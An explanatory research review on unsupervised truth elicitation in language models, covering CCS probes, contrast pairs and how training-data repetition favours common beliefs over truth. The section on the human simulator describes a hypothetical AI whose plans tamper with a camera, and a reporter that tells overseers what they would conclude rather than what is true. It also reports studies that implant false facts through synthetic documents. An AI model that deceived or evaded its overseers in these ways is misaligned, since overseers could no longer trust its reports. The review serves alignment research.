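# Telling truth from common belief in unsupervised truth elicitation

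## Truth, what a model believes and what people commonly say

Unsupervised truth elicitation tries to get a language model to tell true claims from false ones without giving it any correct answers to learn from. A language model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, which contains both accurate information and mistakes that people keep repeating. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed an influential method for finding what a model knows even when its output is false. However, a method can score well on most questions while following something other than the truth.

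The true answer to the question "Does shaving make hair grow back thicker?" is no. A razor cuts the hair at the skin and leaves the root alone, and stubble feels coarse only because its ends are blunt. Most people would probably still answer yes. A method might then return the truth ("no"), the answer most people would give ("yes"), or the model's own best estimate, which could be either one depending on what the model picked up from its training text. If the method returns "yes", either it failed to find the model's correct belief or it accurately reported a mistaken one.

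Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give exact definitions that keep truth and model belief apart. They describe the world with one causal model (a set of variables and the influences between them) and the system's picture of the world with another. An answer y to a question about a variable Y is truthful if Y really has the value y. The answer is honest if no other value is more probable according to the system's own picture. In symbols, for every possible value y′,

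Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | o),

where o is what the system observes and the subscript A marks its own picture of the world. Their example is a weather reporter that receives readings of temperature, rainfall and wind but none of sunshine. If it infers from the readings that the sun was shining, and reports this, the answer is honest even on a day when the sky was in fact overcast.

Friedl and colleagues also prove that, in suitable environments, the honest answers of a system with enough capability and information are exactly the true ones. Current models do not always meet those conditions. Benchmarks score answers against the truth, so a low score can mean that the method reads the model badly or that the model is wrong.

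Common belief is different because it is a fact about people. It is the answer most people would give, whether or not that answer is true. A model can contain the information that shaving does not thicken hair and also that most people think it does. Both would be accurate, and both would help it predict text. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) argue that representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous individuals is useful for predicting what people write on the internet. They think it likely that models do so.

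Models have also mixed up fact and belief in their ordinary answers. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, tested fifteen models, including GPT-4o and models from the Claude 3 and Llama 3 families, on questions of the form "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" The right answer is yes whether or not p is true, but the models gave it 92.1% of the time when p was true and only 54.4% of the time when p was false. Those models are two years old and the figures may not hold for newer ones, but they show that a model can handle information about both facts and beliefs and still answer whether p is true when asked whether someone believes it.

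Philosophers and computer scientists dispute whether language models believe anything. Sceptics argue that a model only estimates which words are likely to come next. The usual reply is that keeping track of what is true may be a good way to make those estimates. Farquhar and colleagues don't try to settle the dispute. They care that something in the model causes consistently successful predictions, and they would like to access it. "Model belief" can similarly mean the information a model uses as its own best estimate of how things are, if it has one. It might not have one, because a model that imitates many kinds of speaker might have an estimate for each of them and none of its own.

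### Why anyone wants to do without labels

The usual way to make a model more accurate is to train it on questions paired with correct answers, called labels. This works as long as people know the answers. Burns and colleagues point out that a model trained to imitate human writing may learn to reproduce common misconceptions, and that a model trained to produce text people rate highly may learn to make errors the raters cannot detect. They attribute these problems to what training rewards, so they do not expect larger models alone to fix them.

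An experiment in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how large the gap can be. The task was to pick which of two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, was more likely to be the man's. The bloggers had stated their gender, so the true answers were on record. Five human annotators got 60% right on 100 test pairs, and 53.8% on the 48 examples meant for teaching a model. Internal coherence maximization (ICM), a search for labels that are logically consistent and mutually predictable to the model, reached 80% without any human labels, as good as the result with the true answers supplied.

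The human figure comes from a small sample, but the comparison is still useful because a method that only reproduced the annotators' opinions would have scored about as badly as they did. On this task, at least, the model had better information than the people available to label the data, and the method extracted some of it.

A less radical alternative is easy-to-hard generalization, in which developers train a model on easy questions with known answers and hope that what it learns carries over to hard ones. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical problem with both approaches, which is that people most want to use them on tasks where nobody has correct answers to check the results against. People may therefore not notice that a method has learned the wrong thing until it does serious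 damage. Researchers have to test these methods on questions with known answers instead, and those questions may lack whatever makes the real tasks hard.

### The human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the best-known account of how human judgements can mislead an AI system. It describes an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, people look at the predicted footage, and the system carries out a plan whose footage looks good. Some plans replace the diamond with a fake or interfere with the camera, so the footage looks fine even though the diamond has gone. But to predict that footage correctly, the system must represent internally that the camera no longer shows the room.

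To get this information out, the developers add a "reporter", a component that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do perfectly well in this training:

- The *direct translator* takes the predictor's internal picture of the situation and puts it into human terms.
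- The *human simulator* works out what a person who saw the footage would conclude, and reports that.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in simple cases. But when a plan tampers with the camera in a way no person could notice, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

When the human labels contain errors, training favours the human simulator, which reproduces each error, over the direct translator, which does not. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such errors aside because the problem remains without them. If two reporters fit the training data equally well, the data cannot determine which one training will find. They accept that adding more cameras or more attentive judges might help in practice, but are not content with this because they expect that it could fail against sufficiently sophisticated plans.

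It is surprisingly hard to rule out the simulator by rewarding a side effect of honesty. One proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* was to reward reporters whose answers vary more when the predictor's internal state changes. In the document's counterexample, a reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider compatible with the footage. Its answers would vary enough to earn the reward but would still reflect only what a person could have guessed.

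Friedl and colleagues turned the argument into theorems. They use the term "evaluation simulator" because the judge need not be human. Their example is a system that learns to predict whether computer code is correct. An engineer labels the training examples and gets every one right. The labels then fit "the code is correct" and "the engineer would call the code correct" equally well, and the two differ only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to see. If the judge makes mistakes in training that follow a pattern the system can learn, then every system that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator. If the judge makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training could produce an evaluation simulator.

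This second result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that a training procedure may produce a simulator if it does not favour any one of several equally capable systems, but it does not establish how often this happens. It also covers only training that depends solely on a system's behaviour. Methods that examine the system's internals and use no human judgements are outside its scope, and that is a large part of the appeal of unsupervised elicitation.

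A method that works without a human judge cannot copy a particular labeller's errors, but it can still pick up the model's information about what people in general believe. The model has this information because it learned from text that people wrote.

### Reading a model from the inside

*Pretraining* is the long first stage of a model's development, in which developers train it to predict missing or upcoming words in an enormous amount of text. The model processes a sentence through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on these activations. It is usually linear, which means that it multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score.

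Many unsupervised methods work with *contrast pairs*, which are two copies of the same question, each followed by one of two opposite answers. Burns and colleagues use the question "Are cats mammals?", followed by "Yes" in one text and "No" in the other. They feed both texts to the model and record the activations for each. The two texts differ in their last word and in whether they are true. To remove the effect of the last word, the researchers subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. They hope that most of what remains reflects the difference between true and false.

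The shaving question shows why this is only a hope. The two texts in its pair differ in whether they are true and also in whether they match what most people think, and subtracting averages removes neither difference. Most people believe the false text about shaving, but they believe the true one about cats and mammals, so the cat pair can't be used to distinguish truth from common belief.

There is some evidence that activations hold information that a model's output does not reveal. Burns and colleagues placed a run of wrongly answered questions before the test question to try to mislead the model. Most of the models they tried still answered well. The exception was UnifiedQA, a question-answering model whose accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe to give confident and opposite scores to the two halves of a contrast pair. On UnifiedQA's activations,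 its accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8% with the misleading questions added, so the probe was evidently not just repeating the output. But the test questions were about things like the sentiment of reviews and the topics of articles, where widespread misconceptions are rare, so the result has little bearing on whether the probe had found truth or common belief.

Researchers often report performance as *AUROC*, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen true claim higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value of 1 means that every true claim scores above every false one. AUROC does not depend on the score threshold used to separate "true" from "false".

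### Salience and popularity

Two properties help explain which feature a method ends up following. *Salience* is how prominent a distinction is to the model. A distinction is more salient if it separates the activations more strongly, or if the model can more easily predict labels based on it. *Popularity* is how often the training text asserts a claim. It differs somewhat from common belief, because people write a lot about some things and rarely write down others, but a widespread misconception will often be popular in this sense too.

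Salience and popularity are different things, as experiments with irrelevant features show. Canavan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and altered one solution in each pair at random. When they added exclamation marks and other punctuation, the accuracy of most methods stayed within 5 percentage points of the original. When they changed the grammatical tense, most methods stayed within 2 points. But when the prompt indicated that some character agreed with the chosen solution, most methods lost more than 10 points. The researchers hypothesize that the character's agreement is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense.

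None of these features is a popular claim. An exclamation mark asserts nothing, and the training text contains nothing about whether an invented character agrees with a particular sum. Punctuation was only mildly distracting in this experiment, but it could become highly salient in other data, for instance if half of the texts ended in a long row of exclamation marks.

The same researchers found a more realistic case in LIAR, a collection of statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each statement has one label for factual correctness and another for political stance, and the two are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether the statements were correct, every method except those that combined many probes still produced labels that matched political stance better than correctness. Political stance here means which side a statement favours, which is different from how many people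 repeat it.

A distinction can also be too obscure for an unsupervised method to find. Wen and colleagues built pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. This was expected, because the model's idea of a good poem has little to do with the sun. Without labels, a method can find truth, or any other feature, only if the model and the task description already make it prominent.

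A popular misconception may affect only a few questions in a dataset. In a set of 1,000 questions, for example, five might concern popular misconceptions, while the common answers to the other 995 are correct. A probe trained on these questions gets almost all of its signal from the 995, where "true" and "commonly believed" produce the same labels. Common belief is then a *confound*, a feature that correlates with truth in the data, so a method that tracks common belief appears to track truth. A method that reported only common belief would score 99.5%, getting only the five misconceptions wrong.

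## How repetition in training text favours common answers

Language models pick up common beliefs because people write them down so often. During pretraining, a model reads part of a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually follows, without checking whether the passage is true.

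### From frequency to probability

The penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. Suppose that the same opening words occur many times in the training text, and that answer A follows them a times and answer B follows them b times. If the model gives A a probability of p and B a probability of 1 − p, its total penalty is

−a log p − b log(1 − p).

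This is smallest when p = a / (a + b), which is A's share of the cases. A model that put all its probability on the true answer would do very badly in training wherever people had written the false one, because the penalty grows without limit as the probability the model gives to the actual next word approaches zero.

The question about shaving can serve as an example, with invented numbers. Suppose that 1,000 passages in the training text discuss whether shaving makes hair grow back thicker. Of these, 900 assert that it does and 100 correct the mistake. If the model has no idea what kind of passage it is reading, its best prediction is "thicker" with a probability of 90%. But the corrections probably appear in different places from the assertions:

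| Kind of text | Passages that assert "thicker" | Passages that correct it | Best probability for the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 890 | 10 | 1.1% |
| Scientific | 10 | 90 | 90% |
| Both together | 900 | 100 | 10% |

A model that picks up on the style of a passage can therefore make better predictions than one that does not. When the prompt resembles a scientific text, the nine-to-one ratio turns around and favours the truth. When the prompt could be either kind of text, the model does best to mix the first two rows. If w is the probability that the text is scientific, the true answer should get a probability of

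0.9w + 0.011(1 − w).

For a neutral prompt, w is 0.1 and the result is 10%. The true answer becomes the more likely one only when w rises above 0.55.

So a model can represent both answers, and the context determines which one it gives. This matters for truth elicitation because the wording of every method's questions is part of that context. The same model might give the myth when a question reads like a forum post and the correction when it reads like an exam paper.

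Real training is more complicated than this. Training text rarely repeats exactly the same opening words, so a model has to generalize across different wordings. Corrections often repeat the myth to deny it. Developers also train chat models further after pretraining, which can shift the balance towards accurate answers. Still, the basic picture is standard. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes a base model, which has had only pretraining, as having learned the distribution of language in a large collection of text. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) gives a formal account in which counts from the training text act as a prior, the model's starting assumption before it takes the evidence in the prompt into account. An association that is common enough in the training text can then outweigh a rarer one that the prompt supports.

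### How often a fact appears and how well models know it

The first large studies of repetition looked at how it helps models learn correct answers. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", these are documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The accuracy of the open model BLOOM-176B rose from 25% on questions with about 10 such documents to above 55% on questions with about 10,000.

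People who could read the relevant background text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest documents, the opposite of the models' pattern, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) twice, the second time after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped significantly on questions that originally had many documents, so the number of relevant documents probably affects accuracy. The document counts are rough. The researchers read a sample of 300 documents, and only about 60% contained information that helped with the question.

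*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) used a simpler measure of popularity, the monthly views of a subject's Wikipedia page. Its dataset, PopQA, contains about 14,000 questions, many of them on obscure subjects. Accuracy rose with popularity in nearly every category of question, and the correlation was stronger for larger models, at roughly 0.4 for the largest version of GPT-3 and 0.1 for a small GPT-Neo model. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-3 got only 19% right, compared with 15% for a far smaller model. The models also often defaulted to the most common answer of the right type, such as "red" for a question about a colour. A model can therefore give a common answer even when nobody has made a false claim about the subject.

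These models are now old, and the pattern is less uniform in recent ones. *Beyond Questions* (2026) compared 600 entities at three levels of popularity. It reports precision, the share of a model's statements that are correct, and recall, the share of the known facts that the model produces. For DeepSeek V3.2, both rose with popularity. For GPT-5.4, recall rose from 0.34 to 0.472 but precision fell from 0.69 to 0.622, so the model produced more of the known facts about popular entities, but a larger share of its statements about them were wrong. Llama 4 Scout's results barely changed with popularity.

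A subject's popularity might increase some errors as well as correct answers. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates errors based on associations the model has learned about a subject from errors with no such basis. Saying that Sydney is the capital of Australia would be an error of the first kind. Between the least and the most popular subjects, correct answers rose from 5% to 52% of the total, errors based on learned associations rose from 1% to 14%, and errors without such a basis fell from 94% to 34%. A model trained on a lot of text about a subject is thus much more likely to be right about it, but when it is wrong, its answer is more likely to sound plausible.

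Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, tested whether a well-known wrong answer draws models away from a less well-known correct one. They changed the wrong options in multiple-choice questions and kept the questions and correct answers the same. They again measured popularity by Wikipedia page views. In their most demanding version, all three wrong options were more popular than the correct one. Across 22 open models, the average correlation between answering correctly and the popularity of the chosen option was −0.86 on one dataset. However, the design of this version guarantees a strong negative correlation, because every wrong option is more popular than the correct one.

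Changes in accuracy are better evidence, and they are much smaller. Replacing three random wrong options with very popular ones raised accuracy from 44.9% to 45.5% for Llama 3 8B and from 29.3% to 33.6% for Gemma 2 9B. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that models can easily rule out world-famous names that have little to do with the question. Other results do show a pull towards popular options. Accuracy fell from 65.1% to 58.7% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 62.8% to 55.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When one very popular wrong option appeared beside two moderately popular ones, the four open models with detailed results lost between 3 and 6 percentage points. However, popularity here refers to the name alone, and many people can look up a famous person without anyone giving that person as the answer to the question.

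### Training on a mixture of true and false claims

A more direct test is to control how often each version of a claim appears in a model's training text. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on texts about 52 items of established knowledge. Each item had a correct answer and a plausible false one, such as "cheetah" and "tiger" for the fastest animal. The texts imitated social media, encyclopedias, news, forums and academic writing, and the researchers varied the share that gave the false answer.

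| Share of texts with the false answer | How often the models then gave the false answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | more than 55%, with a peak of about 64% |

The paper's abstract gives the figure of more than 55% for the whole range from 50% to 100%, but the detailed results support it only for the top of that range. With an even mixture, the models gave the false answer less than a third of the time, probably because their original pretraining data already contained the correct answers many times, so correct answers were still more frequent overall. Models often kept giving the correct answer for a long stretch of training and then switched to the false one within a short period. The share of responses that matched neither answer stayed fairly stable, so the false texts mostly replaced correct answers with false ones and did not make the models noticeably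 less definite.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on worked mathematics problems to avoid the influence of earlier training data. Some of the solutions were correct, and others applied the same false rule every time. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the models gave the false solution a higher probability than the correct one in 72% of pairs. When 80% followed it, this happened in 90% of pairs. These percentages count how often the false solution was more probable, so they need not match its share of the training text. But they show that repetition alone can make a consistent error more probable than the correct answer.

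### Scattered errors and shared errors

Even if errors are common in its training text, a model might still do better to learn a compact system that produces the true answers, because it has limited room to store information. True statements describe the same world, so they tend to support one another. For example, one rule for multiplication is enough to check any number of products, whereas random mistakes follow no rule and each has to be memorized separately.

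A second reason, unrelated to storage, is that wrong answers can differ from one another. Suppose that 40% of texts give the correct answer to a question and 60% give a wrong one. If the wrong texts divide evenly among 12 different answers, each wrong answer appears in only 5% of texts, so a model that only copied frequencies would appear to favour the truth. If all the wrong texts agree, the wrong answer leads by 60% to 40%.

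Krestnikov's experiments separate these two effects. In the main version, each problem appeared twice in training, once with a correct solution and once with a random error. The usual test compares the correct solution with one wrong solution. On this test, a model with 86 million parameters favoured the correct solution in 87.4% of cases. But each problem had about 12 possible errors on average, and a model that copied frequencies would have spread its probability across them and passed the test as well. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the errors that could have occurred:

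share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(false₁) + P(false₂) + …).

A model that copied frequencies would score exactly 50% on this measure. The 86-million-parameter model scored 59.0%, so truth had a modest advantage in this setting. Smaller models showed no preference for the truth on this data, although the measure is biased downwards for very small models. With four random errors for every correct solution, the larger model scored 36.1%, still above the 20% that copying frequencies would give.

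The result changed when all the wrong solutions to a type of problem followed a single false rule. The correct solutions then scored between 43.5% and 48.8%. Most of the shortfall from 50% arose because the false solutions were slightly shorter, which made them more probable. Among solutions of equal length, the scores were 46.7% to 49.3%. The pattern was similar in larger models, with 418 million to about 3 billion parameters, where correct solutions scored about 55% to 57% against random errors and about 50% against a consistent false rule.

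Krestnikov found the same thing in ordinary text. In half of the training paragraphs from Wikipedia, a fixed set of replacements turned every "France" into "Japan", every "Paris" into "Tokyo", and so on. The models favoured the true paragraph in only 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs, so they showed no general tendency to favour true text over consistently altered text.

In one further condition, the error varied from problem to problem but was predictable from a single digit in the problem. The correct solution's share fell to 43–45%. The models may have moved towards the false system or become less sure of the correct answer, and the data don't show which. The correct solution was still more probable than the specific error that the training text would have used.

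The evidence for the compression explanation is weaker than the evidence that scattered errors lose. Krestnikov tested the explanation with false rules that required a model to store 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. If models reject errors because they take up space, the correct solutions should have scored higher as the false rules became longer. Instead, they scored 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, respectively. Krestnikov therefore withdrew an earlier claim that the experiments had identified compression as the mechanism. The 55.6% score is also an exception to the main pattern, because the correct solutions came out ahead even though the false rule was perfectly consistent. This may be because the rule affected only the first multiplication in each solution, but nobody has shown that.

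Popular misconceptions are closer to systematic errors than to random ones. People who are wrong about shaving nearly all make the same mistake, and they can point to coarse stubble as evidence. More data may not help much. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to each trivia question in five large text collections, and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between the collections' counts. Different collections will thus often contain the same popular claims, which is one reason to be careful with agreement between models trained on them.

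A misconception about hair departs from the truth much less than the claim that France is Japan, but it still conflicts with everything else in the training text about how hair grows. Writers also have more reason to discuss a famous myth once they know it is false, so the text may contain more corrections than a survey of public opinion would suggest. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) looked at claims that people have probably both promoted and refuted in the training text, such as the idea that handwriting reveals personality. As its title indicates, the models believed the myths less than people do. Older models did worse on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, on which larger models tended to give more false answers. How often a model repeats a misconception seems to depend on the misconception, the model and its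 later training, so a model will not necessarily give the popular answer.

### What is known about activations

Most of the evidence so far concerns models' outputs, while probes work on activations. It remains a conjecture that popular claims are also more prominent in activations, though a claim that appears thousands of times in the training text might well be represented more strongly than one that appears twice.

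The most relevant experiments implant false facts in a model and then examine it with probes. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used another language model to write academic papers, news articles, textbooks and other documents set in a world where a false claim was true. In one such world, people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each of 24 false claims, the researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. The claims ranged from plausible recent events to obvious falsehoods such as "gravity follows an inverse cube law".

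They then trained truth probes on true and false answers to general-knowledge questions and applied them to the implanted claims. A probe passed only if it classified the false claim as true and the claim it replaced as false. Probes passed most of the time for every group of claims except the most obvious falsehoods. A truth probe can therefore reflect the claims in many of a model's training documents, even when those documents are all wrong.

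However, the probes may still have been tracking belief. After the training, the models used most of the false claims in practical tasks and defended them in debates, so they may really have come to believe them. The experiment changed how often the models had read a claim and what they believed at the same time, so it does not show that the probes track popularity rather than belief. The training also involved more than repetition. Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents worked better than paraphrases of the same description, and the documents gave background and supporting reasons as well as the claim itself.

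Comparing training with prompting makes the result more worrying for probes. The researchers also gave the model a persuasive prompt for the false claim instead of training it, and the probes again mostly classified the claim as true. But when told to ignore what it had been taught and answer from common sense, the prompted model often went back to the true answer. Models trained on documents did this much less. At least in the prompted models, the probes seem to have detected what the context asserted more than any settled belief.

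The activations still contained some trace of the difference. In a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 true and 20 false facts and trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones, including the implanted ones. The probe correctly classified most of the implanted falsehoods on topics it had not seen in training, but missed the most plausible ones. Training such a probe requires correct labels for some of the false claims the model has absorbed, which an unsupervised method does not have. The probe may also have relied on side effects of the implanting. The synthetic documents used more words that express surprise than ordinary web text does, and part of the probe responded to how normal a statement seemed.

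A theoretical model gives one reason to suspect that a "truth" direction in the activations could instead be a direction for frequent answers. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a very small network on sequences of two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as a country followed by its capital. In each sequence, the attributes were either both correct or both random. A network that can distinguish correct first attributes from random ones can therefore better predict the second.

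The network learned in two stages. It memorized the usual attribute for each subject within about 1,000 batches of training examples. Its activations began to separate correct sequences from incorrect ones along a straight line only after around 7,500 batches. The network did this by comparing the attribute in the text with the one it had memorized. In this setting, the "correct" attribute is by definition the one that appears most often with the subject. The same mechanism would presumably mark a misconception as true if it were the usual answer.

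Ravfogel and colleagues present the network as a proof of concept and do not expect large models to use exactly the same mechanism. But some of its assumptions hold outside the toy setting. In a collection of news articles, annotators marked 2.1% of the events as definitely not having happened, and two such events occurred in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. Llama 3 8B gave the correct ending of a factual statement a probability 4.55 times lower when the statement followed false sentences than when it followed true ones.

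Whether a model relies on truth or on plausibility may change during training. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 3 models saved at different points in pretraining. They showed each version some labelled claims that were obviously true or obviously false, then asked about surprising truths and common misconceptions. The labels fit both "what is true" and "what sounds true", so the model had to rely on one or the other. The models switched back and forth between the two during pretraining without settling on the truth. On a similar arithmetic test, where a tempting pattern competed with the correct calculation, the larger model went from 81% to 0% and back to 81.7% over only about 40 billion tokens of training, out of several trillion. The tests measured outputs, but the results suggest that both distinctions can be available to a model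 at once.

Churina and colleagues come closest to measuring how repetition affects a model's internal processing. They converted each layer's activations into scores for the next word and subtracted the false answer's score from the correct one's. In the last layers, the correct answer led by about 3 to 4 points when 10% of the texts were false. The false answer led by about 1.5 points at 50%, 4.5 at 90% and 7.3 at 100%. Repetition therefore affects the model's activations as well as its answers. But these scores measure which word the model is about to produce, whereas an unsupervised probe finds whatever best separates the two halves of its contrast pairs. A direct test would be to train models on claims that are equally false but appear different numbers of times, then measure how strongly the activations separate each claim from its denial.

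## What a consistency-based probe rewards

Even if a popular misconception is prominent in a model's activations, a method could still find the truth if its training objective favoured truth over every other feature. Burns and colleagues designed contrast-consistent search (CCS) to do this. They argued that truth has a logical structure that few other features in a language model are likely to share. A statement and its negation cannot both be true, so if "Yes" has a probability of 0.9, "No" should have a probability of 0.1. CCS trains a probe whose scores follow this rule.

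### Building and training the probe

CCS starts from contrast pairs for a set of yes-or-no questions without answers. For a question q, let x⁺ be the text that ends in "Yes" and x⁻ the text that ends in "No", and let φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻) be the model's activations at the last token of each. Researchers first normalize these by subtracting the group averages:

φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺ and φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻,

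where μ⁺ is the average over all the "Yes" texts and μ⁻ the average over all the "No" texts. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the difference in wording as the most salient feature of the pairs, so without this step a probe would probably just learn to recognize the word "Yes".

The subtraction shrinks the gap between true and false texts if most of the right answers are the same. Suppose that true texts sit at +1 and false texts at −1 along some direction in the activations. If half of the right answers are "Yes", both averages are 0 and the subtraction changes nothing along this direction. If 90% are "Yes", the "Yes" texts average 0.8 and the "No" texts −0.8. After the subtraction, a pair whose right answer is "Yes" sits at 0.2 and −0.2, so its gap has shrunk from 2 to 0.4. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*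 points out that Burns and colleagues used balanced training data in all their experiments, and reports that imbalance can stop CCS from working. Someone who doesn't have the correct answers cannot easily check whether the data is balanced.

The probe turns the normalized activations into a score between 0 and 1:

p(x) = σ(θ · φ̃(x) + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts the weights θ and the constant b to make a loss as small as possible. For each pair, the loss is the sum of two terms:

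- The *consistency* term, (p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))², is zero when the two scores add up to 1.
- The *confidence* term, min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))², is zero when at least one of the scores is 0.

Each term on its own has a useless solution. A probe that gave every text a score of 0.5 would be perfectly consistent, and a probe that gave every text a score of 0 would have no confidence loss.

| Score for "Yes" text | Score for "No" text | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
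|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe therefore minimizes the loss by giving one half of each pair a score of 1 and the other half a score of 0. The loss does not use the correct answer.

To answer a question, the trained probe averages its two estimates that the answer is "Yes":

p̃(q) = ½ [p(x⁺) + (1 − p(x⁻))].

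An average above 0.5 counts as one answer and an average below 0.5 as the other.

### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS in 2022 on six models and ten datasets, covering tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews and choosing the more plausible ending to a story. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because its training data had included most of the datasets. Across the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, which the researchers had adjusted so that each of the two possible answers came up equally often. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%, so the activations contained a good deal of information that CCS missed. CCS was 12.7 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers on T5, but 2.2 points less accurate on RoBERTa.

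A probe trained on one task often worked on others. Probes trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly better than probes trained and tested on the same task. Burns and colleagues concluded that models may represent truth in a way that does not depend on the task, and that CCS may approximately find this representation. But a probe for the answer most people would give could transfer between these tasks just as well, because most people can tell whether a review is positive.

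CCS also needed very little data, and sometimes did well with a single contrast pair. Burns and colleagues took this as a sign that truth is salient in the activations. One pair contains almost no information about how truth differs from other features, so the result also suggests that the direction's prominence mattered more than the logical structure in the loss.

They found further evidence of salience with a simpler method, the PCA probe, which uses principal component analysis and has no consistency term. It takes the difference within each normalized pair,

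d = φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻),

and finds the direction w, of length 1, along which these differences vary most. It then classifies each question by whether w · d is positive or negative. This probe averaged 70.1%, only about one point below CCS.

### Any yes-or-no feature can reach the optimal loss

The argument for CCS depends on few features other than truth having a low loss. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the loss does not guarantee this. Their first theorem shows that for any rule h that assigns 1 or 0 to every question, there is a probe that reproduces h and has the lowest possible loss. The rule could be "the correct answer is yes", "most people would answer yes", or even "the question has an even number of letters".

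The proof is to write down the probe and substitute it into the loss. Let

p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q).

The consistency term is then

(h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q))))² = (h(q) − h(q))² = 0.

The confidence term is min(h(q), 1 − h(q))². Since h(q) is either 0 or 1, the smaller number is always 0, and so is this term. The total loss is 0, which is the minimum because both terms are squares. The probe's average prediction is ½ [h(q) + (1 − (1 − h(q)))] = h(q), so its answers follow the rule exactly.

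A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, because σ only approaches those values. The second theorem therefore starts from any probe and, for any rule g, constructs another probe with the same loss whose answers follow g. The new probe keeps the original scores wherever the original answer agrees with g. Everywhere else, it replaces each score p with 1 − p, which reverses the answer. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The sum of each pair differs from 1 by 0.1, so the consistency loss stays at 0.01.

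The original confidence term does change in this example, from 0.04 to 0.01, because it only looks for scores near 0 and ignores those near 1. This gives CCS a slight downward bias. A probe that had to give every text the same score would do best with 0.4, and there is no reason to prefer that to 0.6. Farquhar and colleagues therefore prove the second theorem for a corrected version,

min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺), 1 − p(x⁻))²,

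which is 0.01 both before and after the reversal.

The theorems do not show which probe CCS will learn. A linear probe can only use information encoded along a direction in the activations, and it would be surprising if a model represented whether a question has an even number of letters. Farquhar and colleagues say that the outcome depends on inductive biases, the tendencies of a training process to reach some solutions before others. These can vary with the wording of the prompt, the training algorithm and the model. The problem also occurs in experiments. When the researchers added irrelevant words or made-up opinions to the questions, the trained probes often followed those additions.

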